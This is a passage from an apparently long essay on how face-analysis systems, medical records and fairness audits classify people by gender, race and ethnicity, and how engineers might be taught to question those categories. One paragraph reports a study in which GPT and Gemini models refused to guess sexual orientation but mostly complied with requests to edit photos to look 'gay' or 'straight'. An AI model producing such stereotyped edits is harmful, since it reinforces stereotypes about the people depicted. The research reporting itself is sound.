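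Worse photographs from the African parliaments are unlikely to explain the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru examined South Africa's portraits separately because they were of good quality and included both lighter and darker members. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker women in that set and no one else. This doesn't prove that skin colour itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that the training data may also have lacked certain face shapes and ways of presenting oneself as a woman or a man. In *Auto-essentialization* (2021), Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna connect the two problems historically, describing the two-gender scheme itself as a racialised tool of colonial power.

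*Gender Shades* measured unequal errors within a scheme of two genders, and Keyes questioned the scheme. A company can correct the errors without changing the scheme. Microsoft and IBM released new versions within six months of the audit, and VentureBeat reported that, in a 2018 follow-up test, Microsoft's service misclassified only 1.5% of darker-skinned women. Amazon's, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31%. When Scheuerman and colleagues published their results in November 2019, Microsoft's service was right about every #woman photograph they counted, but wrong about more than a quarter of the trans men and, because it had only two gender labels, every non-binary person. Buolamwini and Gebru had already called the binary labels "reductionist".

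In reply to the Amazon audit, ITIF noted that Amazon advises a confidence threshold of 99% whenever a mistake could hurt someone. Rondina and colleagues tested that advice on 400 photographs, half of them of people with Down syndrome. Amazon's and Clarifai's services both classified 85% of the males with Down syndrome correctly, compared with 94% and 97% of the other males. About 5% of the photographs of males with Down syndrome got a wrong answer with at least 99% confidence, so the threshold would not have caught those errors. It would also have left many more of the males with Down syndrome without an answer. Amazon's service was both correct and at least 99% confident for 66% of them and 90% of the other males. The percentages are rough because each group had only 100 photographs. The tests also date from 2023 or earlier, so they may not describe Amazon's current model.

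### What the vendors changed

Two of the three companies in *Gender Shades* have since stopped offering gender classification to the general public. Rondina and colleagues could not test IBM's service because the company was withdrawing it. In 2022, Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that it would retire features that predict gender, age, emotion, hair and makeup. Existing customers had until June 30, 2023 to stop using them. Microsoft warned that people could use such predictions to stereotype others or unfairly deny them services. It kept the technology for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people.

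Google never sold a gender classifier of this kind, but its image-labelling service returned words such as "lady" until the company removed gendered labels in 2020. In *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives*, Ferreira and Valença (2026) compared the documentation of Google, Amazon and Face++ with a list of 19 recommended practices. They praised Google for the removal and criticised Amazon and Face++ for saying little about their training data and for leaving out non-binary people. Their audit covers what the companies publish, so it cannot show whether the classifiers' error rates have changed.

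As of 2026, Amazon's service still returns a gender and an age range for each face. Smaller companies sell the same function, including Hive (*Demographic Attributes*) and Realeyes (*Demographic Estimation API*). Researchers also still divide faces into women and men. In *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) split their 220 photographs by perceived binary gender to test how a model links faces with occupations.

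With general-purpose models, a developer can block a question without removing the associations the model has learned. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) tested a GPT model and a Gemini model on sexual orientation, which is even less plausibly visible in a face than gender is. Both consistently refused to say whether a person in a photograph was gay or straight. When shown two people and asked which was more likely to be gay, both refused more than 90% of the time. But they generally complied with requests to edit a photograph so that the person looked "gay" or "straight". One refused between 17% and 30% of these requests, depending on the set of photographs, and the other refused almost none. To make such an edit, a model must have learned some stereotype of what gay people look like.

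### Is sex or perceived gender what these programs detect?

The gender classifiers that Scheuerman and colleagues tested seem to have responded to appearance, which people can change with hormones, clothes and makeup. The College Fix's *Researchers find facial recognition software recognizes sex, not gender identity* read the results differently. Its reading matches one reply to Keyes, that the programs detect sex and nobody should expect them to detect identity. But if the services had detected sex assigned at birth, they would have called nearly all the trans men female, and they called 70.5% of them male. As detectors of birth sex, they would have been right about roughly 30% of the trans men and 13% of the trans women.

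Amazon replies that Rekognition predicts how a face looks. This is a better description, and perceived gender is sometimes what somebody needs to know. A researcher who studies whether drivers stop less often for women needs to know whom the drivers took for women. A blind person who uses Seeing AI may want to know what a sighted person would notice. MetaCPAN's *Paws::Rekognition::Gender*, a programmers' reference that reproduces Amazon's documentation, also includes the company's advice against using the predictions for decisions that affect a person's rights, privacy or access to services.

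If perceived gender is the target, though, the right test is to compare the output with onlookers' judgments, and onlookers can disagree or be unable to tell. Amazon's service allows for neither, and it returns the prediction in a field named "Gender", so software built on it can easily drop the qualification that the gender is only perceived. Keyes found the same omission in 12 papers that used such tools to study people, mostly on social media. None mentioned the tools' assumptions about gender. One checked the software against words such as "mother" and "husband" in Twitter users' self-descriptions, and the software matched them for 82% of the women and 86% of the men. Another research group cited work of this kind as evidence that the method was reliable.

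### The sex field in a medical record

Clinicians often need to know a patient's sex, but a single field marked "male" or "female" may record the sex assigned at birth, the current legal sex or the patient's gender. Hospitals use that same field to address patients, interpret blood tests and decide whom to invite for screening.

Daphna Stroumsa and three colleagues described how this can go wrong in *The Power and Limits of Classification* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2019). A 32-year-old man whose record listed him as male came to an emergency department with severe abdominal pain. He told the nurse that he was transgender and that a home pregnancy test had been positive, but she did not treat the case as urgent. Hours later, doctors found that he was in an advanced pregnancy with a serious complication, and the baby was stillborn. "Male" described his gender correctly but was a poor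 guide to whether he could be pregnant, and it seems to have outweighed what he said.

The same field affects the result of a common kidney test. Laboratories measure creatinine, a waste product from muscle, to estimate how well the kidneys filter the blood. Under a formula that American laboratories have widely used since 2021, a 40-year-old with 1.2 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre scores about 78 if recorded as male and 59 if recorded as female. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease when the score stays below 60 for three months, so changing the recorded sex could change the diagnosis.

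The formula uses sex largely as a stand-in for muscle, since men have more muscle on average, much as the hospital program used cost as a stand-in for medical need. A trans man who has taken testosterone for years may have gained muscle, so it is unclear whether his birth sex or his gender would give the better estimate. A doctor can instead use a blood test that depends less on muscle.

Two proposals for reform would separate sex from gender in records, but they differ on which to record by default. In 2022 the US National Academies recommended asking about both sex assigned at birth and current gender, and collecting gender by default unless there is a specific need for sex. A 2025 review for the British government by the sociologist Alice Sullivan recommended that public bodies record sex by default and ask about gender identity separately. Either would help engineers more than the present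 mixture. A model trained on old records may learn "male" from some patients' anatomy and other patients' identity, and its designers can't tell from the label which was recorded.

### Recognising ethnicity

The clearest evidence of ethnicity recognition in surveillance comes from China. The *New York Times* reported in April 2019 that police in Sanmenxia had used a face-recognition system 500,000 times in one month to check whether people were Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Procurement documents showed that almost two dozen police departments had sought such technology since 2018. In 2020 the surveillance research firm IPVM published a test report by Huawei and Megvii, the company behind Face++, on a camera system with a "Uyghur alarm". Huawei said this was only a test and nobody had used the system in practice. Megvii said its products were not designed to target ethnic groups.

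What a facial recognition alarm for Uyghurs detects depends on its training labels. China officially recognises 56 ethnic groups and prints each citizen's group on their identity card. If developers took their labels from those records, the alarm would go off for faces that resemble those of people registered as Uyghur. It might go off for some Kazakhs and miss someone with a Uyghur father and a Han Chinese mother, even if that person is registered as Uyghur.

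"Ethnicity" can mean appearance, ancestry or self-identification, and each requires a different kind of evidence. Suppose two sisters have the same parents, but strangers usually take one for South Asian and the other for Middle Eastern. A researcher would have to ask onlookers how the sisters look to them. The sisters have the same ancestry, and family records or DNA could provide evidence of it, although a DNA test only compares people with reference groups that its makers selected. Only each sister can say how she identifies, so a classifier can't determine this from a photograph. If it labels the sisters differently, it could be right about their appearance and wrong about their ancestry.

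Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type over race because people who call themselves Black in the United States have many different skin colours, and racial categories differ between countries. They thought race labels were suitable for other audits, such as audits of programs that predict reoffending, where the question is how a system treats people whom society has already classified.

According to Scheuerman and colleagues, the large American services left ethnicity out of their face analysis in 2019, while Clarifai, Kairos, Face++ and Betaface included it. Unequal error rates would be a reasonable worry about a program that counts visitors by ethnicity, but they are a minor one for the Uyghur alarm, which would harm Uyghurs more if it made no mistakes.

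### The looping effect

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking argued that classifying people often changes them, a possibility the discussion of photographs has so far left out. In what he called the looping effect, experts classify a group, its members learn of the classification or are treated differently because of it, and they change. The experts then have to revise what they believe about the group. This does not happen with electrons, which behave the same whatever physicists call them.

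Hacking's main example was multiple personality. Around 1970, when American psychiatrists began to diagnose it more often, a typical patient had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17. Patients had learned from doctors, books and television what someone with the disorder was like, and their new symptoms became part of the standard description.

Hacking's effect requires that classification change the people classified, but an automated system can create a feedback loop without doing so. Gebru describes research on software that predicts where crime will occur. The software sends police to mostly Black neighbourhoods, where they make more arrests, and those arrests become training data that seem to confirm the prediction. This can happen even if the residents behave exactly as before.

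There is good evidence for part of the process. In *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025), Jonas Goergen and two colleagues ran 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who believed that an AI system would assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor. If an employer trained its next model on such answers, the model would learn from people who had adapted to the previous one, but the studies did not test this later step.

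Social media users come closer to completing the loop. Many have replaced words they think moderation software will penalise, writing "le$bian" for "lesbian", for example. Moderators can then add the new spelling to their lists, and users can invent another. But this mostly changes how people write, and it may not change how they see themselves.

The evidence for gender classifiers is weaker still. Some trans people in Scheuerman and colleagues' sample wrote that it distressed them when strangers took them for the wrong gender. One woman had spent an hour getting ready before someone in a shop called her "sir". Being misclassified by a machine would plausibly hurt too, and some people might change their hair or makeup to be classified differently. Their new photographs would then strengthen the link between those features and gender in later training data. No study seems to have traced this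 whole process, and many people never learn that a camera has classified them.

### What European law forbids, restricts and permits

Under the European Union's AI Act, biometric categorisation means assigning people to categories based on their faces, voices or other physical traits. Since February 2, 2025, the Act has banned categorising individuals this way to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Gender and age are not on the list. A model that edits a photograph to make someone look "gay" would probably also escape the ban, because it doesn't assign the person to a category.

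The ban does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so researchers can still label faces by race to check whether a collection is balanced. It also does not cover "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The Act's preamble gives the example of sorting pictures by hair or eye colour, but people could dispute whether the wording also lets police sort them by race.

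The Act classes some permitted uses as high-risk, including biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes". Suppliers of these systems will have to manage risks, examine their training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. It is unclear whether this category includes gender classifiers. EU law prohibits discrimination based on sex and age, which suggests that both count as protected attributes. But the Act's preamble refers to a list of sensitive data in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, and that list includes ethnic origin but not sex or age.

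Suppliers originally had to meet these duties from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, gives them until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay does not affect the ban on inferring race.

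A shop in the EU may therefore still use a camera to count women and men. It needs a legal basis under privacy law for processing images of its visitors, and since August 2026 it has had to tell them that the system is running. The Act does not require the shop to include a third gender category.

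## Should designers drop these categories or choose better ones?

A shop that may lawfully count women and men separately could instead count its visitors without sorting them, or sort them in some other way. Benthall and Haynes thought that designers face a dilemma in this choice, at least over race. Americans made racial categories to rank people, so a system that uses these categories helps keep them in place, even if it does so to treat people fairly. But a system that ignores race will learn from the data of a segregated society and reproduce that society's inequalities, and the system's owners will be unable to measure the result.

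### Why a fairness test needs groups

The second half of the dilemma follows from the formulas for group fairness. Let A be an applicant's group, written as 0 or 1, and let Ŷ be a hiring program's answer, where 1 means "recommend". Demographic parity requires that

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

This means the program must recommend the same share of each group. Suppose it recommends 30 of 100 white applicants and 18 of 100 Black applicants. The shares are 0.30 and 0.18, so the program fails. If the employer never recorded race, its files show only 48 recommendations among 200 people, the same total as if the program had recommended 24 from each group.

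Another common requirement, equality of opportunity, looks only at people who deserve a recommendation. If Y = 1 means that someone would do the job well, it requires that

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Suppose 60 of the white applicants and 36 of the Black applicants would do the job well, and the program recommends only people from among these 96. Both sides are then 0.5, so the same program passes. Checking this again requires A, and also Y, a label that somebody had to supply.

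One definition, "fairness through unawareness", requires only that a program not use a protected attribute, such as race. COMPAS and the hospital program that predicted medical costs both met it, which suggests that it guarantees little.

### Letting segregation supply the groups

Benthall and Haynes proposed a third option, in which a system treats segregated populations alike without using anyone's official race. In their account, this could interrupt the cycle that sustains racial categories. In that cycle, people assign others to races and live, study and work apart from them, the separated groups get different opportunities, and the resulting inequality makes the categories look real.

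Designers would first collect yes-or-no facts about each person's appearance (perhaps from photographs), class and national origin. They would add up these facts for each district and scale the totals. They would then use principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of facts that varies most from district to district. Using those weights, they would score each person and put everyone above some threshold in one group. That group would serve as A in the fairness formulas.

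The groups could differ from city to city and change over time, so nobody would have to apply American categories in Brazil. But the designers would still influence the groups by choosing what to record. Suppose a city has four equally large districts, and the designers record only dark skin and low income. The shares of residents with each are 80% and 70% in the first district, 80% and 30% in the second, 20% and 70% in the third, and 20% and 30% in the fourth. The variance between districts is 0.09 for skin and 0.04 for income, so the method groups people by skin. Suppose the designers also record who rents and who receives benefits, and in every district the shares happen to equal those for low income. The three facts about class vary together, with a combined variance of 0.12, so the method groups people by class instead, even though the same people live in each district.

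A second version replaces districts with social ties. It adds together the facts about the two people in each pair of acquaintances and finds the combination that varies most between pairs. This can miss segregation. Suppose a tenth of the population has foreign-born parents and knows only others like themselves, while half the population has a high income and mixes freely with the other half. If everyone has equally many ties, the variance of the sum is 0.36 for foreign-born parents and 0.5 for income, so the first component would reflect income. Later components might reveal the minority, but somebody would have to decide how many to use.

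Benthall and Haynes had not tested the design, and they acknowledged that the groups might not match any recognised race. They thought a mismatch might also reveal discrimination that nobody had named. That is possible, but a person would have to tell such a discovery from a meaningless pattern.

Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, agreed with much of the diagnosis but rejected the proposed solution. They argued that race is a social construction that still has power over people's lives, and that replacing it with race-like groups avoids addressing the problem. Groups derived from housing may be of little use for studying courts or employers. People would also take the new groups for races, as customers of DNA-testing companies do with genetic ancestry.

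A case Benthall and Haynes themselves describe supports this last objection. Facebook once let advertisers choose audiences by "ethnic affinity", which it inferred from the pages and posts that users engaged with. The company insisted that ethnic affinity was not race. ProPublica found that advertisers could still use it to stop Black, Hispanic and Asian users from seeing housing advertisements, which is illegal in the United States.

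### Race as several measurements

Hanna and colleagues would keep race as a category but stop treating it as a single attribute. They adapted a scheme by the sociologist Wendy Roth that separates several meanings of "race" and matches each to the questions it can help answer.

| What "race" means | How researchers measure it | What it may suit |
|---|---|---|
| The group a person identifies with | Open question | Voting, social networks |
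| The box a person ticks | Fixed list on a form | Population change, rates of disease |
| What others see at first sight | Observer's first impression | Racial profiling |
| What others infer from contact, such as an accent or surname | Observer's later judgement | Discrimination in jobs and housing |
| What a person thinks others see | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
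| Physical appearance | Skin colour, hair, facial features | Discrimination, health care |

A man might tick both "Black" and "White" on forms, though strangers usually take him for Latino. An audit of police stops that relied on his self-reported race could miss the reason an officer stopped him.

How race is measured can change the findings. Hanna and colleagues cite a comparison of five ways to measure race in American data, each of which gave a different picture of inequality. They also cite evidence that people's reported race sometimes shifts after they lose a job or go to prison. Other researchers attribute these shifts to measurement error. If the shifts are real, race is partly a result of the inequality that an audit is meant to explain.

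Measuring race in several ways does not settle which measure should count. A lender's program might recommend loans for equal shares of the applicants who tick "Black" and "White", yet favour those who look white. Hanna and colleagues would choose the measure that reflects how the harm occurs. This is sensible, but auditors would need a theory of the harm before they start, and annotators would have to classify people by sight to measure how they look to others.

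They also doubted that group fairness is enough, because it treats all groups as interchangeable and ignores the hierarchy among them. Sometimes researchers can study racism without labelling individuals. They described a survey of 13 American jurisdictions, nine of which had given predictive policing software data from periods when they were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. An auditor could object to the software on that ground alone. But the investigators had probably needed racial statistics to find the bias.

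### Can sex be separated from its effects?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, deny that race or sex is a trait that people have and that then affects their lives, a view one could still hold even with six measurements. They criticize the causal diagrams that many researchers use to decide whether a difference between groups is unfair.

The standard example is graduate admission to Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, so it failed demographic parity. Within departments the gap disappeared, because more women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents this with two equations:

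department = f(sex)

admission = g(sex, department)

Sex can affect admission directly, which Pearl treats as intentional discrimination, or through the applicant's choice of department. To isolate the direct effect, one holds the department fixed and changes only the sex. This requires modularity, the assumption that either the equation for department choice or the equation for admission can change while the other stays the same.

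Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use Catholicism to explain their objection. Suppose someone wants to know how being Catholic affects a person's chances of getting a job, apart from any effect of going to Mass or accepting the pope's authority. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if no Catholic had ever gone to Mass or recognised a pope, it is hard to say what "Catholic" would mean. These practices constitute Catholicism, meaning that they are part of what it is rather than results of a separate trait of being Catholic.

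In the same way, they argue, the idea that mathematics is for men is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. If equally many women and men applied to study mathematics, sex would mean something different, and we couldn't assume that it would affect admissions as it does now. They add that an admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but this wouldn't be the kind of discrimination that worries us about sex, because nobody steers people with attached earlobes away from certain subjects. So the direct effect of sex is especially objectionable because of the indirect effects that the diagram sets aside.

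The best reply starts from how researchers test for discrimination. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers similar CVs under names that Americans associate with either white or Black people, and the CVs with white-sounding names got more responses. Weinberger (2023) points out in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that the experimenters changed a signal of race, not race itself, and could do so whether or not race is a social construction. He accepts that deciding whether a name signals race takes knowledge of society, so the experiment does not supply the category.

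Weinberger resists treating the employer's perception of race as the real cause, because one employer's perception cannot explain how earlier discrimination affected a candidate's qualifications. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, also question replacing race with perceived race.

Their account of sex gives no rule for deciding which differences are part of sex and which result from it. If lower pay were part of being a woman, we could hardly say that women earn less because of their sex, yet many complaints about pay depend on that claim. The argument still shows designers that adjusting for department, occupation or income assumes that differences in these things are not part of the unfairness, so it is not a neutral technical step.

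### Different categories need different tests

Fairness researchers often write that the variable A stands for "race or gender", as if the two were interchangeable. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (Wang, 2025) gives examples of the problems this causes. The makers of one test for language models collected stereotypes such as "Women should not be in the STEM fields" and applied every stereotype to every group. Their test therefore counts "Asians should not be in the STEM fields" as a stereotype, although the usual stereotype of Asians is the opposite.

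Wang discusses age, gender, race and disability. Age changes predictably, so a system can update it from a date of birth, whereas a recorded gender can become wrong without warning. A person's race seldom changes, but the race others assign to them may depend on the country they are in. "Disabled" covers people who may have little in common except how society treats them, so an average for the whole group can hide serious harm to deaf or blind people.

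American courts also examine a government's use of race more strictly than its use of gender, so a correction that a public agency can legally make for women could be illegal for Black applicants.

An auditor also needs to treat people omitted from a list of races differently from people omitted from a list of genders. The auditor could count someone with a Black and a white parent in both groups, but counting a non-binary person as both a woman and a man would misdescribe them.

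Wang wants anyone who applies a test from one category to another to explain why it fits, but doesn't want a new method for every group. Comparing wages works for many groups, and extending the comparison to disabled people can expose discrimination that researchers had overlooked. Explaining why a test fits seems like little work if it prevents mistakes like the one about Asians.

### What the alternatives cost

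Asking people is the best way to learn how they identify, and some recent datasets do this. For Casual Conversations v2, which Meta released in 2023, 5,567 paid participants in seven countries recorded videos and gave their own age and gender. Sony's FHIBE, from 2025, has 10,318 images of 1,981 people, who agreed to this use, reported their own pronouns and ancestry, and may withdraw later. Asking each person limits the size of a dataset. LAION-400M, which didn't require asking anyone, has about 19,000 times as many usable pictures of people as FHIBE. A fixed list of answers also limits what people can report.

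Skin-tone scales let people test a camera without assigning anyone a race. *Gender Shades* uses a six-type scale that dermatologists designed to predict how skin reacts to sunlight. The Monk scale, which Google released in 2022, has ten tones and covers dark skin in more detail. Ratings on both scales depend on lighting, and neither scale records whether skin is more red or more yellow. They also cannot show that a program does badly on East Asian faces, because East Asian people's skin may be as light as white people's. Hanna and colleagues favour physical categories for some audits of image systems but warn against equating them with race.

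A longer list of categories leaves fewer people out but makes each group smaller. FairFace's seven races, two genders and nine age ranges make 126 combinations. If FHIBE's participants were spread evenly over them, each would contain about 16 people. A program with a 10% error rate for one of these groups would have a 19% chance of making no mistakes on the 16 people tested. Adding a third gender would make 189 combinations of about 10 people each, and the chance would rise to 35%.

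Auditors can leave out small groups or merge them with others. New York City's rules for automated hiring tools let auditors exclude any category with less than 2% of the data. In *A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines*, Turcios, Smith, Boyd and colleagues (2025) warn against diluting identities for computational convenience. One study they examined suggests learning about Black women partly from data on white women and Black men. This provides more data, but it may hide whatever happens only to Black women. Wang advises choosing the few combinations that matter for the task, which keeps the groups larger but requires knowing in advance where the harm will be.

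An "unknown" option spares annotators from guessing, but it can leave people out of an audit. Suppose a program fails for 5% of the people in every recorded race and for 30% of those marked "unknown". A comparison of the recorded races would show no difference. Reporting the "unknown" group's results as well would show the higher failure rate, though not who is in the group.

Designers can correct another omission by including groups that matter locally. Wang cites a finding that 84% of the papers examined from a leading fairness conference used participants from Western countries, and 63% used only Americans. In India, caste may matter more than any American racial category. Indian-BhED, a test set from 2023, covers stereotypes about caste and religion, and most of the language models its makers tested tended to reproduce them. However, the results are hard to compare with those from other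 countries, and recording the caste of real people could expose them to the discrimination researchers want to prevent.

Designers' remaining option is not to classify people. That would suit the shop if it only needs to count the people who come in. The drawbacks are greater for a whole society. France largely avoids official statistics on race, and researchers there often rely on where people's parents were born. That measure puts a Black citizen whose grandparents immigrated in the same group as a white citizen whose family has always lived in France. A company can do something less drastic. It can remove gender or race from what its product reports and keep the labels in a separate dataset for testing. Sony designed FHIBE for this kind of testing.

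### Equal groups, unequal women

Even a test with well-chosen groups can miss unfairness within them. In *Social Norm Bias*, Cheng, Mackey and colleagues (2021) studied programs that guess a person's occupation from an online biography, as a recruiter's software might. They sorted 397,340 biographies from 28 occupations into women's and men's by the pronouns "she" and "he", then removed names, titles and those pronouns before training the programs.

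They also trained a second program to guess the missing pronoun from the rest of the text. They gave women and men equal weight within each occupation to keep the program from relying on occupation. It was right 68% of the time, and the words it treated as feminine or masculine largely matched people's ratings of the same words. They used its score to measure how closely a biography fits the gender norms in the data.

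The researchers then compared women with one another. In occupations with mostly men, the first program tended to recognise a woman's occupation more confidently when her biography read more like a man's. The table gives results for programs that represent a biography by averaging numerical codes for its words. The gap is a typical difference between the shares of women and men whose occupation the program recognises, so a gap of zero satisfies equality of opportunity. The association would be 1 if the program's preference for feminine over masculine biographies rose in step with the share of women in an occupation, and 0 if the two were unrelated.

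| Correction for group fairness | Gap between women and men | Association with gender norms | Association without job-related words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds for women and men | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Separate programs for women and men | 0.060 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Reweighted training data | 0.061 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Fairness constraints during training | 0.035 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Training against a program that guesses gender | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.13 |

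Separate thresholds closed the gap completely but left the association as strong as without any correction. Suppose two women are surgeons, and the program gives "surgeon" a probability of 70% for the one whose biography sounds more masculine and 40% for the other. If the threshold for women is lowered from 75% to 60%, the program correctly classifies the first woman as a surgeon, which improves the figure for women as a group. It still misses the second, because a new threshold doesn't change the order in which the program ranks women.

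Some of the association may be harmless. "Computer" is a slightly masculine word in these biographies, but it is also good evidence that someone is a software engineer. The last column therefore shows results without words that are unusually common in an occupation among both women and men. For programs built on BERT, a more advanced language model, the association was 0.46 with separate thresholds and about zero without the job-related words, so the problem is not inevitable. These results may not hold for current models.

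Another correction needs no gender labels, because it penalises any link between a person's name and the program's chance of recognising their occupation. With a simpler representation based on word counts, it left a gap of 0.074 and an association of 0.74. The method works because names carry information about gender, so it still uses the category indirectly.

### Repairing a classification or giving it up

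These corrections assume the program should keep classifying people. Kate Crawford disputes that assumption in *Atlas of AI* (2021). One of her examples is Samuel Morton, a nineteenth-century American who measured skulls to rank races. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould later accused him of unconsciously skewing his figures, but in 2011 other scientists remeasured many of the skulls and found Morton's figures mostly accurate. Crawford argues that a dispute about accuracy overlooks the main fault, which was the belief that skulls reveal intelligence and that races form a hierarchy.

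She sees the same mistake in how companies respond to charges of bias. When they find that a system makes more errors for some groups, they collect images of more varied faces and retrain it, without asking why they are classifying faces at all or who gains power from it. On this view, making the system fairer may make things worse by improving the reputation of a bad practice.

*Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) surveys 58 critical works and describes the related objection that a formula for fairness doesn't address whether a tool's purpose is just. Equal error rates for Black and white defendants in COMPAS, for example, would not settle whether judges should lock people up for crimes they have not committed.

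Michael Lyons, who helped to create a set of photographs of facial expressions, complained in 2020 that Crawford and Paglen had exhibited the volunteers' faces without permission while criticising dataset makers for taking pictures without consent. His complaint concerns their conduct and doesn't address their argument about classification. A more serious difficulty for that argument is that people who expose unfair systems usually have to classify people too. Buolamwini and Gebru had to decide who was a woman and whose skin was dark before they could find that programs failed on darker-skinned women.

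Crawford is right that no list of human categories is neutral, but that does not make every list equally bad. One useful test is to imagine that the system never makes a mistake. Better data cannot fix the Uyghur alarm, because a more accurate alarm would only do more harm. Nor can it fix a classifier of "losers", because no fact about a face makes someone a loser.

Other classifications pass this test. Hospitals use pulse oximeters, which shine light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen is in the blood. In 2020 American doctors reported that these devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. They could not have made the comparison if the hospitals had stopped recording race. But the light passes through skin, so measured skin tone would be a better category than recorded race for testing future devices.

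## How can engineers be taught to examine their categories?

An engineer choosing between recorded race and measured skin tone for testing an oximeter has to know how light passes through skin and how hospitals decide which race to record. Engineering courses are much better at teaching the optics than the hospital record-keeping. *From Demo to Design in Teaching Machine Learning* (Bilstrup, Kaspersen et al., 2022) cites criticism that university courses on machine learning do not engage with its ethical issues. Proposed remedies include single class sessions, multi-day workshops, lists of questions, and standard forms for recording the answers.

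### Ethics inside technical courses

The computer scientist Barbara Grosz and the philosopher Alison Simmons started a programme called Embedded EthiCS at Harvard in 2017. It brings a philosopher into existing computer science courses, usually for one session, instead of sending students to a separate ethics course. They and five colleagues described the method in *Communications of the ACM* in 2019.

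The philosopher, often a doctoral student, first works with the course's professor to find an ethical problem that the technical material raises. In the session, students learn the ideas needed to discuss the problem and apply them to a case. An assignment follows. For example, a course on designing interactive systems had a session on inclusive design and equality of opportunity. The founders wanted students to meet such problems in many courses, so that thinking about them would become a habit.

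In a machine learning course, the session could follow the lecture on softmax. Students who have just learned that the probabilities must add up to 100% could discuss when that is a reasonable assumption about people. But they may treat a single session as a break from the real course if no later assignment depends on it. *Machine Learning*, a case study from Stanford's Gendered Innovations project, recommends teaching social issues in core computer science courses, alongside introductions to algorithms.

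A teacher planning such a session has to decide which technical choices to discuss. Bilstrup and colleagues use a list of eight choices by the computer scientists Simon Enni and Ira Assent, with a question for each. The last column of the table applies the questions to the shop's gender classifier.

| Design choice | Question | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What should the model achieve? | Does the manager want to count people or to decide what to stock? |
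| Training data | What are good examples of the desired behaviour? | Whose photographs, and whose labels? |
| Data representation | Which features of the examples are relevant? | Faces only, or clothes as well? |
| Model type | What patterns should the model use, and how complex are they? | May it rely on hair length? |
| Optimisation objective | How do we compare competing models? | Are errors about women and men equally bad? |
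| Learning algorithm | How do we search for a model? | How long should training last? |
| Output | How should we present the output? | A label for each visitor, or only a weekly total? |
| Evaluation | How well does the model work in its actual setting? | Would visitors agree with their labels? |

The label set has no row of its own, so a student could answer all eight questions without asking why the labels include two genders. A teacher interested in categories should add a ninth question about which answers the model can give and who chose them.

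Bilstrup and colleagues also reviewed 34 tools and activities for teaching machine learning to schoolchildren. Twenty-one dealt with the choice of training data and only one with the optimisation objective. They found that popular tools tend to demonstrate the power of the technology and leave out the difficult choices in its design.

### Stakeholders and deliberation

Value sensitive design is a method for whole projects. Batya Friedman, who co-wrote *Bias in Computer Systems*, began developing it with colleagues in the 1990s. It combines three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual part, designers work out whom a system affects and which values are at stake, such as privacy or fair treatment. In the empirical part, they use interviews, surveys and observation to learn what those people think and do. In the technical part, they examine how particular features support or obstruct the values.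 Designers go back and forth between the three, so an interview may lead them to revise what they meant by "privacy".

The method distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. Friedman and her colleagues studied both groups in *The Watcher and the Watched* (2006). A camera on a university building filmed a plaza, and a large screen in an office showed the live picture. The researchers surveyed 750 people crossing the plaza and interviewed another 120, some in the office and some outside. Most wanted at least some privacy in public, and more women than men were concerned about the camera.

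In the shop, the manager is a direct stakeholder and the visitors are indirect ones, so a team that interviewed only its client would miss everyone the camera classifies. But interviewing the visitors doesn't tell the team what to do if the visitors' wishes conflict with the manager's. In 2012, Alan Borning, who had helped develop the method, and Michael Muller urged its users to be more careful about presenting values as universal and to give participants a stronger voice.

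*Value Cards* (2021), by Hong Shen and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, makes such conflicts the subject of a class. Students choose a model for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. One set of cards describes the performance of several models, another describes people with a stake in the choice, and a third lists social considerations to check. The students argue from these people's positions and try to agree on a model. They find that the most accurate model may not have the most equal errors.

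If every model in the exercise uses the same categories, though, nobody has to question them. A teacher could instead write one card for a classifier with two genders, another for a classifier that can also answer "cannot tell", and a third for a counter that ignores gender.

### Four concepts from feminist theory

Goda Klumbytė and Claude Draude, of the University of Kassel, and Alex Taylor, of City, University of London, tried a more experimental approach in a series of workshops in 2021. *Feminist epistemology for machine learning systems design* (Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude, 2023) describes the format. Each day, the organisers introduced one concept from feminist theory. Participants explored it in exercises, then used it to design a speculative machine learning system, which they did not have to build.

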